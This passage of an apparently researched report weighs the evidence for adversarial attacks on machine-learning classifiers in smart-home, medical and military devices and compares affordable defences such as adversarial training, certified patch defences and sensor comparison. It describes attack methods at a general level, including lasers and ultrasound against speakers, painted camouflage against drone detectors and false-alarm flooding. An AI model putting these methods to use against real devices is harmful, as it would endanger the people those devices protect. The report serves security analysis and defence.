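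The formula for the drone exercise appears to contain a mistake. The damage term P should fall as an attack gets better, but the slides define it as the mission failure rate under attack divided by the normal success rate. If the drone normally succeeds 90% of the time, an attack that makes 20% of missions fail has a P of 0.22, while one that makes 60% fail has a P of 0.67, so the weaker attack would get the higher score. DARPA could correct this by using the success rate under attack instead, and may have done so since the presentation in March 2025.

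The programme should also produce tools that others can use. In its answers to bidders' questions, DARPA (2025) names a scalable toolkit as a key output and says it wants attacks that are new and repeatable. The long-term aim is software that analyses a system's design and recommends which attacks to try.

No results were public by early December 2026, probably because the exercises were still under way. DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts, lists 51 bids and an end date of January 31, 2028. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million award in May to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

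If the planned four months of preparation began with BAE's contract, the ground-vehicle exercise would run until about February 2027 and the drone exercise until about November 2027. The military may classify the most useful findings, since publishing a list of attacks that work would help an enemy.

### Rules on military AI

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, already requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as intended against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Striped paint and cardboard boxes both fit that description. The directive sets no minimum score and does not list the attacks that testers have to try, so the quality of the testing depends heavily on which attacks the red team thinks of.

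*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software for defence, argues that testing a model only in normal conditions provides no evidence of how it behaves when an adversary is present. This is slightly too strong, because a detector that often misses trucks in ordinary shade will probably also miss trucks whose drivers seek out shade. But good results in normal conditions would not have predicted the Marines' success. The paper recommends software that searches simulated scenes for failures, which could test thousands of paint schemes before anyone painted a truck. It treats jamming and false signals as the next step.

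Moore argued that an army has to retrain its models quickly, but testing them takes time. Directive 3000.09 calls for further tests after a weapon's software changes, to check that the change has not weakened its safety features. If Ukraine followed such a rule, every new Russian paint scheme would require both retraining and testing. Skipping the tests would put the drones back in use sooner, but nobody would have checked whether the new model mistakes a striped delivery van for a military truck.

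The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European company that sells a target finder only to armies therefore has no duty under the Act to test it against adversarial patches. If the company also sold the software to a civilian police force or a security firm, that use could fall under the Act.

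## Do these attacks happen outside the laboratory?

Russia has put tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks, but researchers carried out most of the other attacks described so far, on their own equipment or on stored data. The case for worrying about attacks by anyone else rests on five premises:

1. An attacker can make the classifier give a wrong answer.
2. The attacker can deliver whatever causes the error through a real sensor or network.
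3. The attacker can learn enough about the device to do this.
4. The error does harm before anyone corrects it.
5. No cheaper attack would do the same job.

All five have to hold for the same attack on the same device. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, all five would hold 33% of the time.

### How well each premise holds

There is very strong evidence that attackers can cause errors. The evidence is strongest for home devices, where researchers have measured errors on consumer products, such as an Echo that missed its wake word while music played. Most of the hospital results come from models that researchers trained themselves, and nobody has published a failure rate for a military detector in use.

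Attacks are also easiest to deliver in the home, since lasers, ultrasound and music have all reached ordinary smart speakers. It is just as easy to put paint where a drone's camera will see it. The case for a practical attack is weakest in hospitals, because an outsider usually has to get into the network first, and nobody has produced the smoothed changes to heart recordings through electrodes on a moving person. A dishonest doctor who supplies the image does not need to break into the network.

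Sceptics often dispute the third premise. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that someone trying to evade a network intrusion detector cannot see the model's gradients and usually cannot query it. This is a good argument for a model on a hospital's server, but a poor one for a device that an attacker can get hold of, such as a doorbell sold to the public or a drone that crashes behind enemy lines. Some attacks also need almost no knowledge of the model. In the smart-home experiment by Anthi and colleagues, changing one setting hid more than half of the attack packets.

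Whether an error does harm before anyone can correct it depends mainly on whether a person checks the result. Such harm is most likely with a drone that strikes without an operator's approval. In a hospital, a nurse can look at the patient, but nobody reviews the signals that Cinotti's heart monitor classifies as normal. In the home, most errors only require the owner to repeat a sentence, but a speaker that unlocks the front door could let a burglar in before anyone noticed.

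The fifth premise fails most often. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found that people who attack deployed products have other methods besides adversarial examples. An attacker who cares only about profit would choose to fool the classifier if:

p1 × gain − cost1 > p2 × gain − cost2

Here p1 and cost1 are the chance of success and the cost of fooling the classifier, and p2 and cost2 are those of the best alternative. Suppose a burglar expects to steal goods worth $2,000. A patterned coat that works half the time and costs $500 to develop has an expected profit of $500. Covering the camera, which works 90% of the time and costs $5, has an expected profit of $1,795. Even a free coat that always worked would earn the burglar only $205 more than covering the camera.

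Hackers also have easier options. If they can take control of a camera, for example, they don't need to fool its classifier. Freunek and Rombos (2023) found in *Classification of cyber attacks on IoT and ubiquitous computing devices* that most attacks on connected devices take little effort or skill. Mirai, a malicious program discovered in 2016, infects routers and cameras by trying common default passwords, and it still accounted for most of these attacks when they wrote.

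A dishonest doctor can likewise bill for a longer procedure without altering an image. The fifth premise, that the attacker has no easier method, holds best in war, because jamming does not affect a missile that finds its target with a camera, and painting a target costs little. A barn would hide a truck better than paint, but the truck cannot stay in a barn while it delivers supplies.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

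In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues make the best-known sceptical case. They argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial machine learning. The paper grew out of a 2022 seminar where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

The team obtained data from a security company whose classifier detects phishing pages, which imitate genuine websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the classifier could not confidently label about 9,000 pages. According to slides that Apruzzese and colleagues presented in 2023, the vast majority were simply unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found tricks that scammers have used for decades.

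This sample could easily have missed the most successful attacks, because it contained only pages that the classifier had classified with low confidence. Adversarial examples can make a network produce a wrong answer with high confidence, so a phishing page designed using gradients might have passed as genuine without reaching the experts who review uncertain cases.

The paper also describes Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers of checks that each combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block people who send large numbers of probing messages, and the system does not reveal its verdict immediately. A doorbell camera would lack these protections, because an attacker can test one at home as often as necessary and it may light up as soon as it detects someone.

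Skilled people can also fool a classifier without using gradients. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector in as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team the first, so the number of queries was a poor guide to the effort involved. Researchers rarely measure effort in any other way. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and only three gave a cost in dollars.

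These examples come from the internet, where a scammer can try thousands of variations for almost nothing. A burglar may get only one attempt at a particular house, so guessing is riskier and practising on an identical camera makes more sense. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the team could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients, which is a more cautious claim than the one in its title. The slides end with the same question and the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)".

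### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said somebody had circumvented one of their AI systems, but few described an attack on a model.

| What they described | Reports |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as stealing computing power | 4 |
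| Too vague to classify | 9 |

One of the three evasion reports concerned job seekers who gamed a recruitment system. The other two involved image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the clearer of the two poisoning cases, workers whom the business had hired to label training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them.

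The survey therefore contains no clear case of a deliberate attack on a device's sensor. It is weak evidence about how common such attacks are, because the participants were volunteers, most worked in other fields, and many may not have known whether an error was deliberate.

About half of the participants thought an attack in the next year was unlikely. Those who considered evasion irrelevant most often said that an attacker could not reach the model's input (11 replies), that evasion did not apply to their product (10), or that nobody would have enough reason to try (7). However, anyone can reach a doorbell camera's input by walking past it.

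*When Your AI Becomes a Target* collects earlier and new reports of 32 AI security incidents. It traces many of the incidents to failures to follow ordinary security practice, which is further evidence against the fifth premise.

### What the incident records contain

*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by the American research organisation MITRE, separates real incidents from exercises in which researchers tested a system. Of the 51 case studies numbered 0 to 26 and 42 to 65 in the July 2026 release, 37 are exercises and 14 are incidents. None of the incidents is an attack on a classifier in a home, hospital or military device.

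The closest are two frauds against systems that check people's faces:

- **A tax office in Shanghai.** Two people hijacked the camera input to a face-recognition check, which let them impersonate others. They used the access to send invoices from a fake company and collected $77 million.
- **Unemployment benefits in California.** A man put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences, then wore the same wigs in selfies for the identity-checking company ID.me. He filed at least 180 false claims and received at least $3.4 million. The face check was right that both pictures showed the same man, and the mistake was to accept the forged licences.

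Both frauds made far more money than fooling a doorbell would. Most of the other incidents involve chatbots, language models or tampered software. Another ATLAS incident, described in PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, involves adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. Apruzzese and colleagues probably studied this same incident.

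Fourteen incidents are too few to show that attacks on devices are rare. If one in five real attacks on AI involved such a device, a random sample of 14 would contain none about 4% of the time. The sample is also not random, because MITRE chooses which cases to include. Its 51 cases omit Burger King's advert and Russia's striped trucks, although both are well documented.

The AI Incident Database, another public collection, covers accidents as well as attacks. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) found malicious intent in 8 of the 92 incidents then listed, and one of those 8 involved a spoofed biometric check. Apruzzese and colleagues later searched the database for incidents caused by adversarial examples and found none. The database had grown to more than 1,000 entries by June 2025, so neither count covers most of its current entries.

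For military systems, DARPA says such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The agency was already seeking bids for its SABER programme in March 2025, so this statement probably predates the striped trucks. The attacks may also have gone undemonstrated for lack of testing, since DARPA reported in the same month that nobody had a well-developed way to look for such weaknesses in the AI systems the military already uses.

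### Why attacks may go unrecorded

Confirmed attacks may be scarce partly because the usual reporting methods do not suit them. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, point to several obstacles:

- **Secrecy.** Companies keep their models and data confidential, so outsiders cannot reproduce an attack to confirm it.
- **No distinct bug.** Security databases mostly list faults that a maker can fix. Nearly every model is open to evasion, so there may be no separate fault to list.
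- **Unclear causes.** Even the company may be unable to prove what caused an error.
- **Unclear responsibility.** The AI team may think that an attack is the security team's problem, and the other way round.
- **The wrong questions.** A widely used international scheme for reporting AI incidents has 29 fields, none of which asks about the attacker.

Five of the nine collections that Bieringer and colleagues reviewed rely on public information such as news stories and research papers. An attack that made a camera miss a burglar would seldom appear in these five, because the camera may have no record of the error and the owner would report only a burglary. Armies also have reason to keep quiet when an enemy deceives their weapons.

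Attacks could happen without any appearing in a public database. Suppose, as an invented example, that owners notice half of all attacks, makers correctly trace a tenth of those to an attacker, and a tenth of the traced cases become public. One attack in 200 would then appear in a database. With 200 attacks, there would be about a 37% chance of having no records at all, while 10,000 attacks would produce about 50 records. On these assumptions, the lack of confirmed cases is good evidence against widespread attacks but poor evidence against occasional ones.

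### Replies to the sceptics

Sceptics may be looking for the wrong kind of attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that attacks in the wild may not resemble the sophisticated methods that researchers study. If an attack is any input deliberately changed to fool a classifier, then the phishing pages in the sceptics' own data are attacks, and so is a truck striped to fool a drone. This definition reflects the danger better, because a drone that misses a truck does the same harm whether or not anyone calculated the pattern. However, it also includes mud on a number plate, a trick that needs no research on adversarial examples.

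*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could also attack a malware detector without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best ones. A defence that only hides the gradients would not stop this attack.

The war in Ukraine has provided more evidence of a motive to attack classifiers than of successful attacks. One army has used paint and tyres on equipment it needed to protect, apparently to deceive classifiers. Nobody has published how often this worked, so DARPA could still reasonably say that no one has demonstrated an effective attack in operational settings.

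AI tools may also reduce the skill an attacker needs. Emily Jia of the security company ReliaQuest reports that attackers mostly use AI to save time and effort on methods that already work. In some campaigns, AI helped them produce convincing phishing pages.

This finding concerns ordinary hacking, so it is not evidence that more people are fooling cameras or heart monitors. An AI assistant could help someone train a substitute model or design a patch, but the attacker would still have to aim the laser or paint the truck. AI also makes it easier to break into the device itself, which may make attacks on classifiers less attractive by comparison.

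### Which threats have the best evidence

The table ranks the threats in each setting, from attacks that people have used for their own purposes to attacks that nobody has tested.

| Evidence | Home | Hospital | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for real, and it worked | An advertiser broadcasts a wake phrase | None known | None confirmed |
| Used for real, effect unknown | None known | None known | An army disguises its trucks and aircraft |
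| Worked in a test on real equipment | Someone nearby uses a laser, ultrasound or music on a speaker | An intruder changes the readings sent by a bedside monitor | People hide or move oddly to evade a detector |
| Worked only on stored or simulated data | An intruder alters smart-meter readings | A doctor alters an image to get paid | An army adds reflectors to deceive radar |
| Plausible but untested | Customers poison a wake-word detector | A pilot hides an abnormal rhythm from a wearable monitor | An enemy stages scenes to corrupt training data |

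Some threats fall between two rows. The burglar in patterned clothing belongs just below the laser, because a real printed T-shirt fooled a detector, but that detector was an open-source model, not a home security product. The intruder who adds a tumour to a CT scan ranks above the doctor who alters a photograph, because researchers tested both the altered scans and a route into a hospital, though separately.

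The evidence that these attacks work is strongest for home devices, although the best-documented attacker was advertising hamburgers. The evidence that attackers care enough to try is strongest for military devices. Hospitals have neither kind of evidence, but intruders have long stolen data from them, and some may already have the access they would need to change it.

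## What defences a small device can afford

Confirmed attacks on devices are scarce, so a maker has good reason to prefer defences that need little computation or that also prevent ordinary errors. Extra computation matters more on a heart monitor than in a data centre because it drains the battery. Few researchers have studied the problem on such devices. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers, and none of those on defences dealt with adversarial inputs.

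### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a model resist small changes to its input by attacking it throughout training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a contest between an attacker, who chooses the change d, and an engineer, who chooses the weights w:

minimise over w the average of [ maximum over d of L(w, x + d, y) ], with −e ≤ d(i) ≤ e for every i

The inner maximum is the gradient attack described earlier. For each batch of training images, the computer finds changes that raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. With ten attack steps, each adjustment takes about 11 times as much computation as in ordinary training. The maker does this extra computation in a data centre, and the finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size.

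The loss of accuracy is permanent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each of three standard image collections. The last column gives the average for all the defended models tested on each collection.

| Image collection | Largest change allowed | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack | Average accuracy lost, compared with similar ordinary models |
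|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 3.1% of the brightness range | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 3.1% | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 1.6% | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

All three of these models date from 2024 and are far too big for a small device. The ImageNet model, a Swin-L, has nearly 200 million weights, which at one byte each would take up about a thousand times as much memory as Nagarajan and Polachan's heartbeat model. A smaller network does worse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, trained with a faster form of adversarial training. Without an added safeguard, this training failed in about half of the runs.

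More computing power is unlikely to solve the problem soon. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that for a classifier to match human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. People would score only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer match their labels.

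Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, as Jia and Liao found with heart recordings, and it does not protect against a laser that plays real speech into a microphone. Goodfellow's rule about when a defence reduces total errors roughly indicates who should use it. On ImageNet, the average defended model classified 46.69% of images correctly under attack. If an ordinary model classified none of them correctly, adversarial training would reduce total errors only where attackers supplied more than about 15% of the inputs.

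### Testing against attackers who know the defence

A defence can look strong because researchers tested it with the wrong attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack, which produced the figures in the table above. When they re-tested 49 published defences, all but one were less accurate than their original papers had reported, eight of them by more than 30 percentage points, according to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026). Testing with only one of the four attacks could badly overestimate a model's accuracy, in one case by 89 percentage points compared with the most effective of the four.

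AutoAttack can also overestimate a model's robustness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a group of models that scored 90.8% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but virtually zero under adaptive attacks. The errors were still there, but the models' gradients no longer pointed towards them. The system also picked among the models at random, which disrupted attacks that work by trial and error. A good AutoAttack score is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a randomised model than for an ordinary one.

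### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee that no attack can break, as long as the attacker's change stays below a certain size. The device makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved that this answer cannot change if the total length of the attacker's change (the square root of the sum of its squares) is less than:

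R = (s/2) × [F(pA) − F(pB)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the share of copies that get the most common answer, and pB is the share that get the runner-up. F is the inverse normal distribution function, which converts a share of the area under a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. If s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then F(pA) = 1.28, F(pB) = −1.28 and R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

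The limit of 0.64 is very small for a picture. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, a change of that length would alter each value by 0.64/√150,528, or 0.0017 of the brightness range. That is less than half of one grey level, and an ordinary image file stores only whole levels. A sticker that covers 1% of the picture and alters each value there by half the brightness range makes a change of length about 19, or about 30 times the limit.

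The calculation is also slow, because engineers need many copies to estimate pA reliably. With 100,000 copies at 50 milliseconds each, certifying one input takes 83 minutes. Cinotti's heart monitor, whose model runs in 2.7 milliseconds, would need four and a half minutes per input, but a new input is ready every 78 seconds.

A device could classify 100 noisy copies of each image and choose the most common answer, which would take five seconds at 50 milliseconds per copy. Engineers could calculate guarantees for a set of test images in advance. The maker would then know how many test images were safe, but not whether a particular visitor's picture was. The model also has to recognise objects through heavy noise, which usually makes it less accurate on clean images.

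### Guarantees against patches

A different method guarantees the right answer when an attacker can change part of a picture completely. PatchCleanser, published in 2022, hides parts of the picture behind black squares called masks. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, used 36 overlapping masks, arranged so that at least one would completely cover any square patch of up to 2.4% of the picture. The device then follows these steps:

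1. It classifies the picture 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If some answers differ from the majority, it adds each of the other masks in turn to the pictures that produced them.
3. If one of those pictures keeps its answer under every second mask, the device returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the majority's.

A mask that covers the patch leaves the same picture as if the patch had never been there. Suppose the model classifies the clean picture correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. Then if the first mask covers the patch, the model gives the right answer whatever the second mask is. If the model gives a wrong answer after the first mask, at least one second mask will cover the patch and correct it. Engineers can therefore certify a test image by checking all 666 combinations.

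The team tested this on 2,000 pictures of German road signs.

| Network | Defence | Unaltered signs | Signs with adversarial patches | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (0.73 million weights) | None | 97.9% | 76.1% | none |
| Small | Masks | 93.8% | 72.8% | 1.7% |
| Small | Masks and special training | 93.2% | 80.9% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50 (23.6 million weights) | None | 99.2% | 76.6% | none |
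| ResNet-50 | Masks | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Masks and special training | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

Masks alone guaranteed almost nothing because one mask can hide the number on a speed-limit sign. Training on pictures with two masks already in place taught the network to rely on whatever was still visible.

With ResNet-50, the full defence lowers accuracy by 5.5 points on ordinary signs and raises it by 9.1 points on signs with patches, so it would reduce total errors only if more than 38% of signs had a patch. This comparison probably understates the defence's benefit, because the team placed each patch at a random spot. If a stronger attack fooled the undefended network every time and reduced the defended network's accuracy to its guaranteed minimum of 60.0%, the break-even point would be about 8%.

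PatchCleanser runs the network between 36 and 666 times for each image. At 50 milliseconds a run, that takes 1.8 to 33 seconds, which might suit a fixed camera but not a moving car. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of masks, and reports guarantees for up to 13.4 percentage points more images than PatchCleanser. Another option is to guarantee only that the device will notice a patch. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes a detector that could give this guarantee for almost every image the model classified correctly, when the patch covered about 2% of the image.

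These guarantees cover one patch of limited size. Eykholt and colleagues put several separate stickers on their stop sign, and the stripes on Russian trucks cover most of the vehicle.

### Detectors on the chip and on the server

A device can also look for signs of an attack without changing its model. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) does this by measuring the chip's power use. An adversarial example tends to produce unusual activity inside a network, which slightly changes the current the chip draws. The researchers recorded the chip's normal power pattern for each category on two microcontrollers. The detector compares each new input's pattern with the normal one for the category the model reports, and raises an alarm if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

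In 318,400 tests with images and spoken words, the detector missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. The published percentages imply that roughly 70,000 of the inputs were harmless. That is an excellent result, but the true rate could still be three or four false alarms a day on a device that makes a decision every second. The detector added about 1.6 milliseconds to a model that took just under 1 millisecond. The maker also has to record new patterns whenever the model or chip changes, and perhaps as the chip ages.

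The evidence that the power alarm stops adaptive attackers is much weaker. The simulated attacker knew the alarm threshold but only reduced the change to the input until the alarm stopped, and by then the change no longer fooled the model. A better attacker would search for inputs that produce both a wrong answer and a normal power pattern. Genuine speech sent into the microphone by laser would probably produce a normal pattern without any such search.

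If a server finishes the device's calculation, the server can also check for altered messages without adding work for the device. On a noisy connection, the older detector that Yousefi and Debroy tested averaged about 17% error across altered and genuine messages, mostly because of false alarms. Their noise-aware detector averaged 15.5% in a test with moderate noise and a strong attack. The improvement looks modest, though the two tests may have used different amounts of noise.

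A more useful measure is the chance that the detector rates a random altered message as more suspicious than a random genuine one, where 50% is guessing. For one image classifier, this was 82 to 86% with moderate noise and 47 to 69% with extreme noise. Where the network was split mattered even more. With severe noise and a strong attack, the figure was 99% for a split after layer 18 but 56% for one after layer 20. The attacker in these tests knew nothing about the detector.

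### Comparing sensors and filtering signals

A second sensor of a different kind can expose a false reading that the classifier accepts as normal. How much it helps depends on the rule for combining the two sensors' results. Suppose each sensor has a 5% false-accept rate and a 5% false-reject rate, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 5% |
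| Two sensors, both must report | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two sensors, either is enough | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Three sensors, two must report | 0.7% | 0.7% |

If both sensors must report, an attacker who wants a false reject has to silence only one. This is how a replayed finger signal removed 38% of the alarms in the bedside-monitor study. A majority vote of three sensors is harder to beat, because silencing one raises the false-reject rate to 9.75% but cannot force a false reject. It requires two extra sensors, which add little to the price of a military vehicle but a lot to the price of a $30 doorbell.

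Filters need fewer resources, and they have little effect on ordinary accuracy if they remove only signals that the device never needs. They have to act before a microphone turns ultrasound into audible speech, because a later filter can't remove that speech without removing real speech too. Three of the 20 accelerometers that Trippel and colleagues tested had neither of the flaws that sound can exploit, so good design can avoid these flaws. Software can also reject impossible values, such as a negative electricity reading, but an attacker who knows the limits can stay within them. Smaller network floods, for example, still got past Pashamokhtari's corrected classifier.

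### Protected hardware and different models

Protected hardware makes it harder to copy or replace a model, but it does not stop false inputs. Oesch and colleagues describe several such protections. Secure start-up checks that the maker approved the software and the model, which would stop someone from overwriting the weights. An isolated area of the chip can keep the model secret from the rest of the device, and the maker can withhold the decryption key until the device proves that its software is genuine. These areas usually have little memory, so most designs protect only part of the model. An attacker may be able to work out the protected part if the maker built the model from a public one.

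Hiding the weights from power measurements takes far more resources. One method, called masking, splits every secret number into random parts, so that no single measurement reveals it. In the designs that Oesch and colleagues cite, masking multiplied a combined measure of circuit size and delay by about five. According to an earlier survey summarised by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, masking is too demanding for microcontrollers, but secure start-up and adversarial training are feasible.

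Oesch and colleagues also discuss a less demanding defence, in which the device keeps changing the weights without changing the model's answers. For example, it could double all the weights leading into one artificial neuron and halve those leading out of it. An attacker who averages thousands of power measurements would be combining measurements of different weights. Nobody has yet shown that this works better than existing methods, and an adversarial example would still work because the model's answers stay the same.

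Makers could limit the damage from a stolen model by giving each device a different model. In the simulation by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, attacks built on one altered version still worked on others 45.5% of the time. Oesch and colleagues regard the benefit to a whole fleet as unproven. The usual methods for making models differ are meant for groups of models that vote together, whereas each doorbell would run only one. The protection would probably shrink as an attacker captured more devices. The maker would have to train, test and update every version, and that work would be wasted if the devices shared a password or a software flaw.

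### Which defences also prevent accidents

| Defence | Effect on accidental errors |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Fewer in random noise, more in fog or altered contrast, and more overall |
| Randomised smoothing | Probably fewer from sensor noise, more on clean inputs |
| Masks against patches | Possibly fewer when dirt or a leaf hides part of an object, more otherwise |
| AdvScan | May reveal a failing chip, but not ordinary mistakes |
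| Comparing sensors | Fewer of one kind or both, depending on the rule |
| Filtering signals | Fewer from interference and loose connections |
| Protected hardware | Almost none |
| Different models | About as many, but one flaw is less likely to affect every device at once |
| Human confirmation | Fewer false accepts, no change in false rejects |

Filters and sensor comparison are the easiest defences to justify for a device that may never be attacked. Human confirmation is also cheap to build, but it takes people's attention, and it cannot help when a heart monitor wrongly classifies a rhythm as normal, because the monitor then sends nothing for anyone to check. The maker could reduce this problem by having the monitor send a doctor a random 1% of the recordings it classifies as normal, or about 11 a day, though this would use some battery power and some of the doctor's time.

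### When an attacker wants the alarm to go off

A detector's usefulness depends on how the device responds to an alarm. AdvScan can hold back the model's answer until the power check is complete. On a doorbell camera, this could help a burglar, because any pattern that triggered the detector would make the camera hold back its alert, even if the pattern did not hide the person. Chips that erase their keys when they detect tampering have the same weakness, and Oesch and colleagues warn that taking a healthy drone or heart monitor out of service can do as much harm as an attack.

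The safe response depends on which error is worse:

| Device | What an attacker gains if it shuts down | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker that unlocks a door | Little, since the owner can use a key | Refuse, and ask for a code |
| Doorbell camera | A visit without an alert | Send the alert, marked as suspicious |
| Heart monitor | A patient whom nobody is watching | Keep recording, and tell the patient and the clinic |
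| Interceptor drone | An unguarded perimeter | Hand control to an operator, or return to base if the link is down |

Even a detector that only alerts people lets an attacker waste their time. In *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, Ahsan and Liu (2026) used a hijacked factory sensor to send harmless messages that network intrusion detectors classified as attacks. They knew nothing about the detectors' models and used no gradients, yet between 80.19% and 100% of the messages caused a false alarm. They estimate that a small number of false alarms could delay the investigation of real ones by up to two hours in a day. Retraining the detectors on the harmless messages stopped the false alarms but made the detectors much worse at recognising several kinds of real attack.
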